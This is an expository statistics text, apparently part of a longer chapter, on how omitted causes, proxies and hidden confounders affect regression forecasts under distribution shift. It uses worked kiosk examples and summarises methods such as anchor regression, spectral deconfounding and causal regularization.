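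Chen and Bühlmann proved that when all the covariates are effects of the outcome and the shift moves only their averages, this method's risk does not depend on the size of the shift. The risk does depend on the shift's direction. Without X₃, the shift would move X₁ and X₂ exactly as a change in the outcome would. Any weights that cancel the shift would then also cancel the outcome's effect on the covariates, and the risk would go back to 0.2.

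A simpler correction does even better in this example. The shift is constant and the average outcome has not changed, so the analyst can subtract each covariate's new average and keep the source coefficients, which gives the ideal 0.040. The projection has an advantage if the shift varies from case to case, because its weights cancel the shift in each case.

Both corrections assume that the outcome's distribution has stayed the same. In another of Chen and Bühlmann's examples, the average outcome falls by 2 as well. The projection leaves the average forecast unchanged, so its target risk is 4.066, compared with 0.200 for ordinary least squares fitted to the source. The projection does even worse when the covariates are causes of the outcome, because a shift in the causes then changes the outcome and the projection suppresses that change. Its risk is 16.333, compared with 0.200 for the causal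 predictor. The analyst cannot tell from the unlabelled data alone which of these situations applies.

### Can the mechanism change?

Before including a descendant of the outcome, the analyst needs to know whether, and by how much, the mechanism that produces it can change in the setting where the predictor will be used. Training data can show that the mechanism has changed in the past. The absence of past changes is weaker evidence that it will stay the same, especially when the predictor itself gives people a reason to interfere with it.

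The timing of people's actions also matters. Kühne and colleagues show that the stable blanket from the training graph usually stays valid even if people start to base their interventions on new information, as long as that information is not the outcome or a forbidden descendant. This condition is plausible for someone who edits an application before submitting it, but less plausible for someone who changes one entry, sees how the system responds, and then changes another.

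American credit scoring shows how hard it can be to decide whether to include a variable. Scores have traditionally counted credit cards that a person may use without being liable for the charges. People can change this card history without becoming any more likely to repay, so it can fail as a predictor in the same way as an effect of repayment, though it isn't strictly one. Kühne and colleagues describe companies that charge $1,000 to $2,000 to add a client, in name only, to a stranger's old and well-kept account. They cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a better credit category. In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that its next model would ignore these accounts. Ignoring them leaves overall accuracy about the same but makes scores noticeably less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own. After warnings that exclusion might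 also break a rule on accounts shared by spouses, FICO kept the variable and gave it less weight.

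## What does leaving out a true cause cost?

Leaving out a cause usually makes a forecast less accurate even in undisturbed conditions, and the error grows if that cause shifts. The forecast may also fail when one of the remaining causes shifts, depending on how the missing cause relates to them.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose Y = β_K·X_K + β_M X_M + ε, where the analyst keeps the causes X_K and omits the single cause X_M, and ε is independent of both. Regressing the missing cause on the kept ones gives

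X_M = δ·X_K + U,

where U is the part of X_M that no linear function of the kept causes can predict. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

Y = (β_K + β_M δ)·X_K + (β_M U + ε).

The second bracket is uncorrelated with X_K, so this is the least-squares fit of Y on the kept causes alone. The coefficients and risk are therefore

**b = β_K + β_M δ** and **risk = Var(ε) + β_M² Var(U).**

The coefficients are off by β_M δ, the effect of the missing cause times the coefficients that predict it from the kept causes. This derivation is for a whole population, but *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, shows that the same identity holds for the coefficients fitted to any data set, whatever process produced the data. Econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula, and statisticians call it Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper by William Cochran, who credited Ronald Fisher.

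Leaving out a true cause can produce an error large enough to reverse the sign of another cause's coefficient. At the kiosk, suppose temperature has a standard deviation of 4 degrees and the price noise ε₂ has a standard deviation of 20 cents. Regressing temperature on price then gives a slope of 10 degrees per dollar. If the supplier leaves out temperature and the wrapper count, the coefficient on price is −50 + 6 × 10 = +10, so higher prices appear to raise sales. When head office raises the price by 50 cents, the forecast rises by 5 ice creams, but sales fall by 25.

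### A missing cause that is independent of the others

If the missing cause is independent of the kept ones, δ is zero and the coefficients on the kept causes are correct. Let Y = X₁ + X₂ + e, where all three terms are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The forecast from X₁ alone has the correct coefficient of 1, but its risk is 2, while the forecast from both causes has a risk of 1. The error of the X₁ forecast is X₂ + e, which doesn't involve X₁, so no intervention on X₁ changes its risk. A shift of v in X₂ raises that risk to 2 + v².

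This protection depends on the two effects being additive. If the equation for Y also contains the product X₁X₂, the best forecast from X₁ alone is still X₁, but the missing cause now acts as non-additive noise, and the error becomes (1 + X₁)X₂ + e. Shifting X₁ by v then gives a risk of 2 + (1 + v)², which is 3 with no shift and 18 at v = 3.

### Two causes with a common source

Now suppose a common source C influences both causes and affects Y only through them. X₁ and X₂ each equal C plus their own noise. C and the two noise terms each have variance 0.5, so both causes still have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Regressing X₂ on X₁ gives δ = 0.5 and leaves a residual variance of 0.75. Least squares on X₁ alone therefore gives a coefficient of 1.5 and a risk of 1.75.

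| Forecast | No shift | Shift v in X₁ | Shift v in X₂ | Shift v in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5X₁ (least squares) | 1.75 | 1.75 + 0.25v² | 1.75 + v² | 1.75 + 0.25v² |
| X₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 + v² | 2 + v² |
| 2X₁ | 2 | 2 + v² | 2 + v² | 2 |
| X₁ + X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a cause is missing, the most robust coefficient depends on where the shift occurs. When X₁ shifts, the causal coefficient of 1 keeps the risk at 2 and beats least squares once |v| exceeds 1. When X₂ shifts, X₁ does not move, so the shift adds the full v² to the risk of every forecast based on X₁ alone. When the common source shifts, Y moves by 2v, so a coefficient of 2 is safe and the causal coefficient is worse than least squares at every v.

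An analyst cannot recover the coefficient of 1 from undisturbed data on X₁ and Y alone. If all the variables are normal, a system with Y = 1.5X₁ + noise and no missing cause would produce the same data. The analyst can measure X₂ in training, even if X₂ will be unavailable later. For example, a hospital might pay for an expensive scan during a study, fit the model with the scan included, and then keep only the coefficients on routine measurements. Otherwise, the analyst needs training data in which something has shifted X₁, which is what anchor and instrumental-variable methods use.

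An analyst who cannot measure X₂ may still be able to limit the possible damage. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the omitted-variable formula to flexible machine-learning regressions and expresses the bias through shares of explained variance. For one kept cause in a linear model, let r be the share of the forecast's error variance that the missing cause would explain, and s the share of X₁'s variance that it explains. Then

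bias² = r × s/(1 − s) × (risk without a shift)/Var(X₁).

Here r is 3/7 and s is 1/4, so when X₁ shifts, the risk of least squares grows with v² at a rate of 0.25. If the analyst had good reason to believe that neither share exceeded a tenth, the rate could be at most about 0.02. That belief has to come from knowledge of the subject, since the training data don't include X₂.

### A missing mediator

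X₂ can also be a mediator, a variable through which X₁ affects Y. In that case, we set X₂ = 0.5X₁ + U with Var(U) = 0.75 and keep Y = X₁ + X₂ + e. If the variables are normal, the training data have the same distribution as in the common-source model, so least squares on X₁ again gives a coefficient of 1.5 and a risk of 1.75.

Raising X₁ by v now raises X₂ by 0.5v and Y by 1.5v. The forecast also rises by 1.5v, so its risk stays at 1.75 however large the shift. The coefficient of 1, which was safe before, has a risk of 2 + 0.25v². *Linear Model and Extensions* describes the coefficient from a regression that omits a variable as the sum of a direct channel and an indirect one through that variable. A forecaster needs both channels, although the indirect one is a bias for someone who wants only the direct effect.

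The forecast fails when the mediator's mechanism changes. Adding v to X₂ gives a risk of 1.75 + v². If something cuts the link from X₁ to X₂, so that X₂ = U, then shifting X₁ by v also increases the risk, which is 2 + 0.25v². At the kiosk, price mediates the effect of temperature on sales. A forecast from temperature alone uses 6 − 50 × 0.05 = 3.5 ice creams per degree, which is right in a heatwave as long as the owner keeps adding five cents per degree. If head office fixes the price, each degree adds six sales, and the forecast is 25 too low on a day that is ten degrees hotter than average.

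### Why a partial list of parents is not enough

These examples show why a subset of the parents is generally not an invariant set. If X₂ is missing, a shift in X₂ changes the distribution of Y given X₁, just as an intervention on Y would. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a change of setting has no direct effect on the outcome, and notes that this assumption is easier to satisfy when analysts measure more of the relevant variables.

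If X₁ and X₂ share a common source, a shift in X₁ alone is enough to break invariance. In training, a high X₁ is partly a sign of a high X₂, but it is a weaker sign when an intervention has raised X₁. If the missing cause is a mediator or is independent of X₁, X₁ alone is still an invariant set as long as interventions act only on X₁.

Magliacane and colleagues separate the resulting error into incomplete information bias, which comes from not using all the variables, and transfer bias, which comes from using a relation that has changed. If X₁ shifts by a constant v in the common-source model, incomplete information bias adds 0.75 to the unavoidable risk of 1, and transfer bias adds 0.25v². More training data of the same kind does not reduce either bias.

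A more distant cause can sometimes replace the missing parent. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives a graph in which Y has two parents, X₁ and X₃, and the environment acts on X₁ and on X₂, a cause of X₃. X₁ alone is not invariant, because disturbances also reach Y through X₂ and X₃. X₁ and X₂ together are invariant, even though X₂ is not a parent of Y. Likewise, an analyst who records the common source C can use the forecast X₁ + C, whose risk stays at 1.5 under any shift in X₁ or C. A disturbance that enters at X₂ itself still adds v² to the risk.

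An analyst who knew the noise level could tell that a cause was missing. Shah, Birmpa and Morrison (2026), in *Learning Non-Gaussian SEMs with Conditional Risk*, work with linear systems that have no hidden common causes. They use the fact that a regression on variables the outcome does not influence reaches the pure-noise risk if it includes all the outcome's parents. If a parent is missing, the risk is higher, provided the regression includes all the causes of the variables it uses. Their method assumes a known noise distribution, which forecasters rarely have, and without it they could not tell whether a risk of 1.75 reflects a missing cause or only noise.

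### Proxies for the missing cause

A proxy is a measured variable that is correlated with the missing one, often because the missing variable influences it. Suppose the analyst in the common-source model cannot measure X₂ but can measure P, which is X₂ plus independent noise of variance 0.25. Least squares on X₁ and P gives coefficients of 1.125 and 0.75.

| Disturbance | Risk with X₁ alone | Risk with X₁ and P |
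|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 1.19 |
| Shift v in X₁ | 1.75 + 0.25v² | 1.19 + 0.016v² |
| Shift v in X₂ | 1.75 + v² | 1.19 + 0.063v² |
| Shift v in P only | 1.75 | 1.19 + 0.56v² |

With the proxy P included, the risk grows sixteen times more slowly under shifts in either cause, but the predictor is now exposed to disturbances to P itself. Including P does harm once a disturbance to P alone exceeds 1, the standard deviation of P given X₁. The same rule applies to including an effect of the outcome.

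Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated a missing variable that influenced both a covariate and the outcome. Adding more proxies for it lowered the squared error and made the distribution of the outcome given the covariates more similar across environments. They caution that no finite set of proxies can fully remove the ambiguity. The environments did not disturb the proxies directly, so the simulation could not show the risk in the table's last row.

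The light tunnel of Kühne and colleagues may be a physical example. They predicted a yes-or-no outcome derived from one light sensor. Predictions from the known causes alone, the lamp's colour settings, had a larger error than predictions that also used two sensors at another position. If background light is a missing cause that affects every sensor, the extra sensors are proxies for it. A method that searched three training environments for invariant and predictive sets of predictors selected the colour settings and the same two sensors, without using the causal graph.

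### Learning about an unmeasured cause from the residuals

Sometimes the missing cause becomes measurable only after training. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) give an example in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*. A hospital laboratory records lifestyle (X₁), blood tests (X₂) and disease (Y), while a research laboratory records blood tests and genomics (X₃) but not disease. The research laboratory wants to predict disease from blood tests and genomics, although no data set contains both genomics and disease.

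The hospital's regression averages over genomics, and the one the research laboratory wants averages over lifestyle. Both must give the same average prediction for any given blood test. Guo and colleagues prove that a predictor can meet this requirement and still be arbitrarily far from the right one.

The hospital's residuals contain further information because X₃ affected Y there too. If Y = φ(X₁, X₂, X₃) + ε, the causes are independent and φ is linear in X₃, the residuals' average cube at given values of X₁ and X₂ is

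(slope of φ in X₃)³ × E[(X₃ − μ₃)³] + E[ε³],

where μ₃ is the mean of X₃. For other smooth functions this is an approximation. If the noise is symmetric, E[ε³] is zero. The research laboratory can measure the skew of X₃ (the middle factor), so dividing by it and taking a cube root gives the slope, including its sign. The residuals' variance would not be enough, because it mixes the effect of X₃ with the unknown noise variance and loses the sign. Suppose the middle factor is 2. Residuals with an average cube of 16 then imply a slope of 2, and an average cube of −2 implies a slope of −1.

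The method therefore requires the noise to be symmetric and the missing cause to be skewed, independent of the recorded causes, and distributed the same way in both places. Guo and colleagues tested it on simulated data with skewed causes, using 10,000 training cases and five random functions of each type. The table gives the average squared error.

| Dependence of Y on the causes | Trained on target outcomes | Residual method | Averages filled in for missing variables | Hospital model averaged over X₁ |
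|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| With interactions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| With interactions and squares | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Linear, with skewed noise | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

With symmetric noise, the residual method performed nearly as well as a model trained on the target outcomes, though results varied widely between functions. In the linear case, the method lost its advantage when the noise was skewed. In a separate test where the missing cause had a large effect, ordinary training matched the residual method with about 100 labelled cases from the target.

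The team also predicted cars' fuel economy, with weight unavailable in training, and got an error of 1.09, compared with 1.46 and 1.48 for the two simpler methods. This is weak evidence, since they resampled a small data set with replacement to get 232 cases. The example also violates the independence assumption, because heavier cars tend to have more cylinders, and the number of cylinders was one of the recorded variables.

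The experiments did not include distribution shift. The research laboratory's predictor also leaves out a cause, because it averages over lifestyle as the hospital recorded it. If people's habits change, its forecasts will be wrong in the same way as those of any model that omits an independent cause.

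## What does a hidden confounder do to least squares on the true causes?

A hidden confounder gives least squares the wrong coefficients even if the regression contains every measurable cause of the outcome and nothing else. Least squares can still predict better than the causal coefficients if an intervention leaves the confounder's influence on the covariates in place, but it can at best match them if the intervention removes that influence.

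### The bias

Suppose X contains exactly the measured parents of Y, so that Y = βᵀX + ξ, where ξ combines the noise and the confounder's effect. With all means at zero, the least-squares coefficients converge to Σ_X⁻¹Cov(X, Y) as the sample grows, where Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the covariates. Substituting for Y gives

**b = β + Σ_X⁻¹Cov(X, ξ).**

The second term is the bias, which vanishes only if ξ is uncorrelated with every covariate. A larger sample does not reduce it. The residuals don't reveal it either, because least squares makes them uncorrelated with the covariates whatever the true coefficients are.

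A hidden confounder can also bias the coefficients of covariates it doesn't affect. In the kiosk example, suppose there is a football match on half of all days. A match raises the price by 20 cents and, at any given price, raises sales by 20 ice creams. The price noise ε₂ again has a standard deviation of 20 cents. Least squares on temperature and price then gives coefficients of (5, −30) instead of (6, −50). The temperature coefficient is wrong even though football doesn't affect the weather, because the owner also charges more on hot days. If head office adds 50 cents to the price, the forecast falls by 15 ice creams, but sales fall by 25. In a heatwave, the errors in the two coefficients cancel as long as the owner keeps adding five cents per degree.

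### Shifting a cause or replacing it

The example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues that appeared earlier has these equations:

A = +1 or −1 with equal chance  
X = A + H + ε_X  
Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

Let H, ε_X and ε_Y be independent standard normal variables, with H unobserved. The causal coefficient of X is 1, and the noise in Y is ξ = 2H + ε_Y, which has variance 5. X has variance 3 and covariance 2 with ξ, so the least-squares coefficient is 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. It exceeds the causal coefficient because X tends to be high when H is high, so it includes some of H's effect on Y.

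As with other missing causes, data on X and Y alone may not reveal this. More independent variation in X reduces the bias. If A had variance a, least squares would give 1 + 2/(a + 2), which is 2 when a = 0 and 1.02 when a = 98.

Now let an intervention set X = t + H + ε_X, the same shift as in the earlier comparison. Least squares has a risk of about 3.22 + 0.44t², which is lower than the causal coefficient's constant risk of 5 up to |t| = 2. Its risk is lower there because H still influences X, so X still helps to predict H.

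That advantage disappears if the intervention replaces X with independent noise of variance s, as when a lottery sets the price. X then contains no information about H, and the risk of least squares is 5 + 0.44s, so least squares never beats the causal coefficient, however small s is.

The next table compares three situations in which X has the same distribution. In the third, H pushes X down instead of up.

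| How X arises | Cov(X, ξ) | Risk of least squares | Risk of the causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2 | 3.67 | 5 |
| Independent of H | 0 | 6.33 | 5 |
| With the influence of H reversed | −2 | 9.00 | 5 |

An analyst who monitored only the covariates would notice no shift at all.

The risk of least squares is 1.33 lower than that of the causal coefficient in training, and 1.33 higher when X becomes independent of H. The risk formulas in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues, 2022) imply that these two differences are always equal in a linear model if the distribution of X stays the same. So if this change is the only one that can occur, the causal coefficients have the lower average risk only when it affects more than half of the cases. They can have the lower worst-case risk even when their average risk is higher.

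### Which interventions make the causal function minimax?

Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes the covariates independent of the hidden confounder. They call it confounding-preserving if the confounder can affect the covariates only through the same term as in training, here H + ε_X. Shifts are confounding-preserving, while reversing the influence of H is neither. A lottery is confounding-removing, and it also counts as confounding-preserving because the definition allows an intervention to ignore that term.

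The earlier decomposition of the risk implies that the causal function f is minimax if at least one of the possible interventions removes the confounding. No predictor has a lower risk than f under that intervention, and f has the same risk under all the possible interventions.

f may not be the only minimax predictor. If the only intervention that removes confounding fixes X at zero, every linear predictor has a risk of 5 there. Least squares then ties with β in the worst case and beats it in training. The result also doesn't account for how likely each intervention is, so a lottery that almost never happens counts as much as one that happens daily.

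### How far from β can a better predictor be?

If all the interventions preserve confounding, some predictors may have a lower worst-case risk than f. Christiansen and colleagues' earlier bound limits the mean squared gap between such a predictor and f to 4Var(ξ), which is 20 in this example.

That limit is loose here because it allows for covariates that reveal ξ completely. For linear predictors and shifts of up to t, the largest possible gap is 16/(2 + t²), which is 8 with no shift, 2.67 at t = 2, and about 0.16 at t = 10. Least squares reaches this maximum at t = 2.

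The bound also shows why β is the unique minimax predictor in a linear model when shifts are unbounded in every direction. For a linear predictor b, the mean squared gap is E[((β − b)ᵀX)²]. If b differs from β, a large enough shift along β − b pushes this gap past 4Var(ξ), so b has a higher worst-case risk than β. Christiansen and colleagues express the condition as a requirement that the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ] can grow without limit. The result holds even if confounding remains under every shift. It does require shifts in every direction, because in the kiosk example heatwaves of any size never reveal the error in (5, −30).

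All of these results again exclude shifts in the confounder itself, which would change ξ.

### Spectral deconfounding

The usual remedy for confounding is an instrument, a measured variable that changes the covariates, affects the outcome only through them, and is independent of the confounder. A could serve as the instrument if the analyst recorded it. Without an instrument, the data in general determine only the sum of β and the bias, as Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018) point out in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*. To separate the two, they assume that β is sparse, meaning that few covariates affect the outcome, and that confounding is dense, meaning that each confounder affects many covariates.

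Under dense confounding, where a hidden variable H affects many covariates, the bias in each least-squares coefficient is small. It adds little risk when one covariate shifts, but can add much more when all of them shift together. Suppose each of p covariates equals H plus its own independent noise, H and each noise term have variance 1, and H adds 2H to the outcome. Each coefficient is then off by 2/(p + 1), which is 1 for a single covariate and 0.02 for 99. If one of the 99 covariates shifts by t, the risk grows by only 0.0004t². If all of them shift by t, the coefficient errors add up to 1.98 and the risk grows by 3.92t².

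The method starts from a singular value decomposition, which splits the variation in the covariates into separate directions and gives each a size. A confounder that moves many covariates at once creates a direction with an unusually large size. The Trim transform caps every size at the median and applies the same operation to the outcomes. The analyst then fits a lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients that sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty reduces how much of the remaining confounding the lasso fits.

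Ćevid and colleagues proved that this procedure estimates β at the same rate as a lasso on unconfounded data. The theorem assumes normally distributed covariates and confounders, at least as many covariates as cases, and further conditions on the covariance matrix. Bühlmann and Ćevid acknowledge that the method leaves some of the bias if confounding affects only a few covariates. They report that it still never seems to do much worse than an ordinary lasso, though its estimates usually vary slightly more.

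They also describe a test on the activity of 14,713 genes in 491 samples of human muscle. For each of 500 randomly chosen genes, they selected predictors among the other genes, once from the raw data and once after removing the influence of measured proxies for confounders. The two selections agreed more closely when made with the Trim transform than when made with the ordinary lasso. This is evidence of stability, but the true coefficients are unknown, so the test cannot show that the selected genes were causes.

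The transform does not help without the penalty. Bühlmann and Ćevid note that with fewer covariates than cases, ordinary least squares gives the same coefficients before and after it. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for boosting, which builds a predictor through many small corrections of its remaining errors. In the paper's linear analysis, boosting has learned a share 1 − (1 − νw)ᵐ of each direction after m rounds, where ν is the step size and w is the weight that the transform gives the direction. With ν = 0.1, 50 rounds are enough to learn 99.5% of a direction of weight 1 but only 5% of a confounded direction of weight 0.01. After 5,000 rounds, the share exceeds 99% for both. The analyst therefore has to stop early, which works only if the effect of the true causes does not lie mainly in the directions that the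 transform slows down.

Dense confounding may not need a special method, since the bias of ordinary least squares also shrinks as covariates accumulate. *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020) makes this case against methods that first estimate the confounders. Nava and colleagues reply that small errors in many coefficients can still add up to a large error in the forecasts, and that penalised methods tend to favour exactly the directions where this happens. Their reply seems right for data with more covariates than cases, where ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

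*Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models* (2023) extends the approach from linear models to sums of nonlinear functions, each of a single covariate, and still assumes dense confounding. *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (2025) applies the Trim transform to random forests.

### Janzing's causal regularization

In a 2019 paper with the same title as Kania and Wit's, *Causal Regularization*, Dominik Janzing argued that penalties against overfitting can also reduce bias from confounding. In his model, the covariates and ξ are random weighted sums of the same many independent hidden sources. The bias of least squares then has the same distribution as its error in a small unconfounded sample, with the number of sources in place of the number of cases. The penalty is therefore useful even with unlimited data.

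In the one-covariate example, ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, gives a coefficient of 5/(3 + λ) with penalty λ. Setting λ = 2 recovers the causal coefficient of 1. But if H lowered the outcome by 2H instead of raising it, least squares would give 1/3, and any penalty would move the coefficient further from 1.

Cross-validation cannot find the right penalty, because the held-out cases contain the same confounding. Janzing instead used an earlier method, developed with Bernhard Schölkopf, that estimates the strength of confounding from the direction of the least-squares coefficients. In simulations with 30 covariates and 1,000 cases, a run counted as a success if its error was clearly below that of both ordinary least squares and a predictor with all coefficients zero, and as a failure if its error was clearly above either one.

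| Method | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, penalty from estimated confounding | 69% | 8% |
| Lasso, penalty from estimated confounding | 55% | 13% |
| Ridge, cross-validation | 8% | 56% |
| Lasso, cross-validation | 15% | 54% |

These simulations used the confounding model that the method assumes. The results on real data are less convincing. On wine ratings, Janzing created confounding by dropping alcohol from the ingredients. The relative error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.8 without correction, 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with the lasso. Setting every coefficient to zero gives an error of 0.5, so ridge was hardly better than using no covariates. Janzing asked readers not to quote the idea without its strong assumptions.

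Vankadara and colleagues later worked out when stronger penalties help. They assumed that the covariates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that their number grows in proportion to the number of cases. If β and the bias point in unrelated directions, the best penalty is always larger for causal prediction than for ordinary prediction, as Janzing had conjectured. If the confounder mostly masks the causal effect, as when H lowers the outcome by 2H, the best penalty for causal prediction is smaller and can even be negative. If the least-squares coefficients are perpendicular to β or point against it, the best penalty is infinite, which sets every coefficient to zero.

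The analyst therefore has to know the strength of confounding, which is hard to estimate reliably. Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* that the Janzing–Schölkopf estimator generally does not converge to the true value in high dimensions. They derived an estimator that does, but it still requires the assumption that the causal and confounding mechanisms are unrelated.

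Spectral deconfounding and Janzing's method also differ in which directions they shrink most. Under dense confounding, the bias lies in the directions where the covariates vary most, and the Trim transform shrinks those. In Janzing's model, the bias tends to lie where the covariates vary least, and ridge regression shrinks those directions most. An analyst who picks the wrong method may therefore shrink β and keep the bias. A few dominant directions suggest that the covariates share hidden influences, but are not evidence that those influences also affect the outcome.

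## What happens when the shift acts on the hidden confounder itself?

Even a forecast with the correct causal coefficients can be wrong by any amount if the hidden confounder shifts far enough. Suppose a tournament brings a football match near the kiosk every day for a month, instead of every other day. The crowds raise sales by 10 ice creams a day, but the average price also rises by 10 cents, which lowers sales by 5, so the kiosk sells 5 more a day than usual. A supplier who knows the true effect of price predicts 5 fewer than usual. The error of 10 is the crowds' own effect on sales, which the causal coefficients leave out.

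The same thing happens in any linear model. The causal predictor's error is ξ, which includes the confounder's effect. The earlier guarantees all assume that the distribution of ξ stays the same.

### A confounder that moves

The earlier one-covariate example needs only a small change. A now moves the confounder H instead of X:

A = +1 or −1 with equal chance  
H = A + ε_H  
X = H + ε_X  
Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

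The noise terms are independent with variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is still 1. X has variance 3 and covariance 7 with Y, so least squares gives 7/3. Now suppose a new environment has H = h + ε_H, and an intervention may also add u to X. The error of a forecast bX is

Y − bX = (3 − b)(h + ε_H) + (1 − b)(u + ε_X) + ε_Y.

Each unit increase in H raises X by 1 and Y by 3, with 1 of that 3 coming through X and 2 directly from H. With a coefficient of 3 on X, the prediction therefore changes by the same amount as Y under any shift in H.

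| Coefficient | Risk under shift h in H | Risk under shift u in X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 5 + 4h² | 5 |
| 2 (least squares after removing the variation due to A) | 3 + h² | 3 + u² |
| 7/3 (least squares) | 3.22 + 0.44h² | 3.22 + 1.78u² |
| 3 | 5 | 5 + 4u² |

When H shifts, the causal coefficient is worse than both least-squares coefficients at every h, including zero. Least squares on the original data does better than the coefficient of 3 up to a shift of 2.

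Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot an example of this kind, in which the analyst already knows that the causal coefficient is 1. Both kinds of least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 have a lower error than the causal coefficient at every shift in H. Anchor regression protects against shifts in H if its anchor, here A, acts on H in training. In the model above, γ = 5 gives a coefficient of about 2.71 and a risk of 4.02 + 0.08h², which is lower than that of least squares once the shift exceeds about 1.5.

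### No fixed coefficient survives both shifts

Only b = 1 has a bounded worst-case risk if X can shift without limit, and only b = 3 does if H can. So if both can, no linear predictor on X has a bounded risk. The argument extends to several covariates, because only b = β keeps the risk bounded when every covariate can shift without limit, and its error contains the full effect of H.

The causal coefficient keeps a weaker guarantee if H can shift only a limited distance. If X can shift without limit and H by at most m in either direction, the causal coefficient's worst-case risk is 5 + 4m², and every other coefficient's is infinite. These assumptions may reasonably describe a setting where people can set prices freely but the population changes slowly, but they are a poor description of a model that moves to a hospital with very different patients.

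### Can the covariates reveal the shift?

A forecaster who knows h can do better than any fixed coefficient allows. If only H has shifted, the best forecast is 2X + h, with a risk of 3 at every h. The average of X in the new environment is h, so the forecaster could estimate h without seeing any outcomes.

Reddy and colleagues simulated a case where this kind of information matters. The hidden confounder's average differed between environments. Y rose with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data showed Y falling as X rose. Three methods designed for distribution shift gave the same wrong direction. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, recovered the right one.

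With normal noise, a shift in X gives the covariates exactly the same distribution as an equal shift in H, so the forecaster can't use them to tell which one shifted. If X has shifted by u and H has not, the best forecast is 2X − u, so the forecaster should subtract the new average of X instead of adding it. A forecaster who picks the wrong sign has a risk of 3 + 4u² if X shifted by u, or 3 + 4h² if H shifted by h.

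García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, use unlabelled covariates from the new environment to produce a full distribution for each outcome. Their model lets the covariates change freely, but it requires ξ to average zero in both training and test and to keep the same covariance with the covariates. A shift in the average of H breaks the first condition. In the example, a forecaster who learned the model's formula from environments that shifted X would subtract the average, and the forecasts would be off by 2h after a shift in H. If the training environments had shifted H instead, the formula would give the right forecasts but a "causal" coefficient of 3.

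In simulations with four sample sizes and three numbers of covariates, the prediction intervals covered the outcome about as often as intended. This is encouraging for shifts that satisfy the model, but an interval centred 2h away from the right place will miss the outcome too often, however well its width is calibrated.

### What a proxy adds

A measured proxy for H can separate the two kinds of shift. Suppose W equals H plus independent noise of variance 0.25, and this relationship does not shift. If W is available for every new case, the forecast X + 2W has a risk of 2 however far X and H shift. The impossibility result does not apply because it assumed that every covariate could shift.

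Ordinary least squares on X and W gives a different forecast, with coefficients of about 1.36 and 1.45, because W is noisy and X carries some extra information about H. Its risk is lower without a shift, at about 1.69, but grows by 0.03h² when H shifts and by 0.13u² when X does.

The proxy is often unavailable for new cases, so researchers have developed methods that use proxies only in training, or in training and in an unlabelled sample from the new environment.

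### Proxies in training only

In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) adapt anchor regression to cases where the anchor was not recorded. This hidden anchor may be a confounder, such as smoking habits or socioeconomic status. Their method requires X, Y and one or two proxies for the anchor during training, but only X afterwards.

Anchor regression adds a penalty to the usual squared error. Writing R for the forecast error Y − bX, the penalty is γ − 1 times

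E[RA]² / E[A²],

which is the part of the squared error that A predicts. In the example this part is (3 − b)². Now suppose the analyst has only W₁, which is A plus independent noise of variance 1. Replacing A with W₁ leaves the numerator unchanged but doubles the denominator, so the penalty is half as large as it should be. An analyst who sets γ = 5 to guard against shifts up to h² = 5 is actually protected only up to h² = 3.

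The analyst could compensate by doubling the penalty, but one proxy doesn't reveal how noisy it is. A second proxy W₂ with its own independent noise solves the problem, because

E[RW₁]E[RW₂] / E[W₁W₂]

contains neither noise variance. It again equals (3 − b)². Oberst and colleagues proved that two proxies recover the full anchor regression guarantee in linear models, provided that each proxy reflects every direction in which the hidden anchor varies. If both proxies measured income and neither measured smoking, the predictor would gain no protection against a change in smoking.

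The methods were tested on hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities. For each city, the models were trained on three seasons and used to predict the fourth, with temperature as a proxy that was unavailable at test time. In 11 of the 20 cases, cross-validation chose no penalty, which is just least squares. In the other nine, the average squared error was 0.537 for least squares and 0.531 with the penalty. A version that also used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season averaged 0.525. It beat least squares in eight of the nine cases and was worse by 0.001 in the other. The average improvements over least squares were only about one percent with the penalty and two percent with the added temperature data.

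### Finding the hidden groups

When the confounder is a hidden group, such as a social class, a shift may change the groups' shares. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, assume that everything within a group stays the same. Their method needs the covariates X, the outcome Y, a proxy W and a "concept" C in training, but only unlabelled X from the new environment. The concept carries the whole effect of X on Y within each group. For example, X might be a patient's raw records and C a physician's summary of their relevant content. If the hidden group reflects income, the proxy could be the region where the patient lives.

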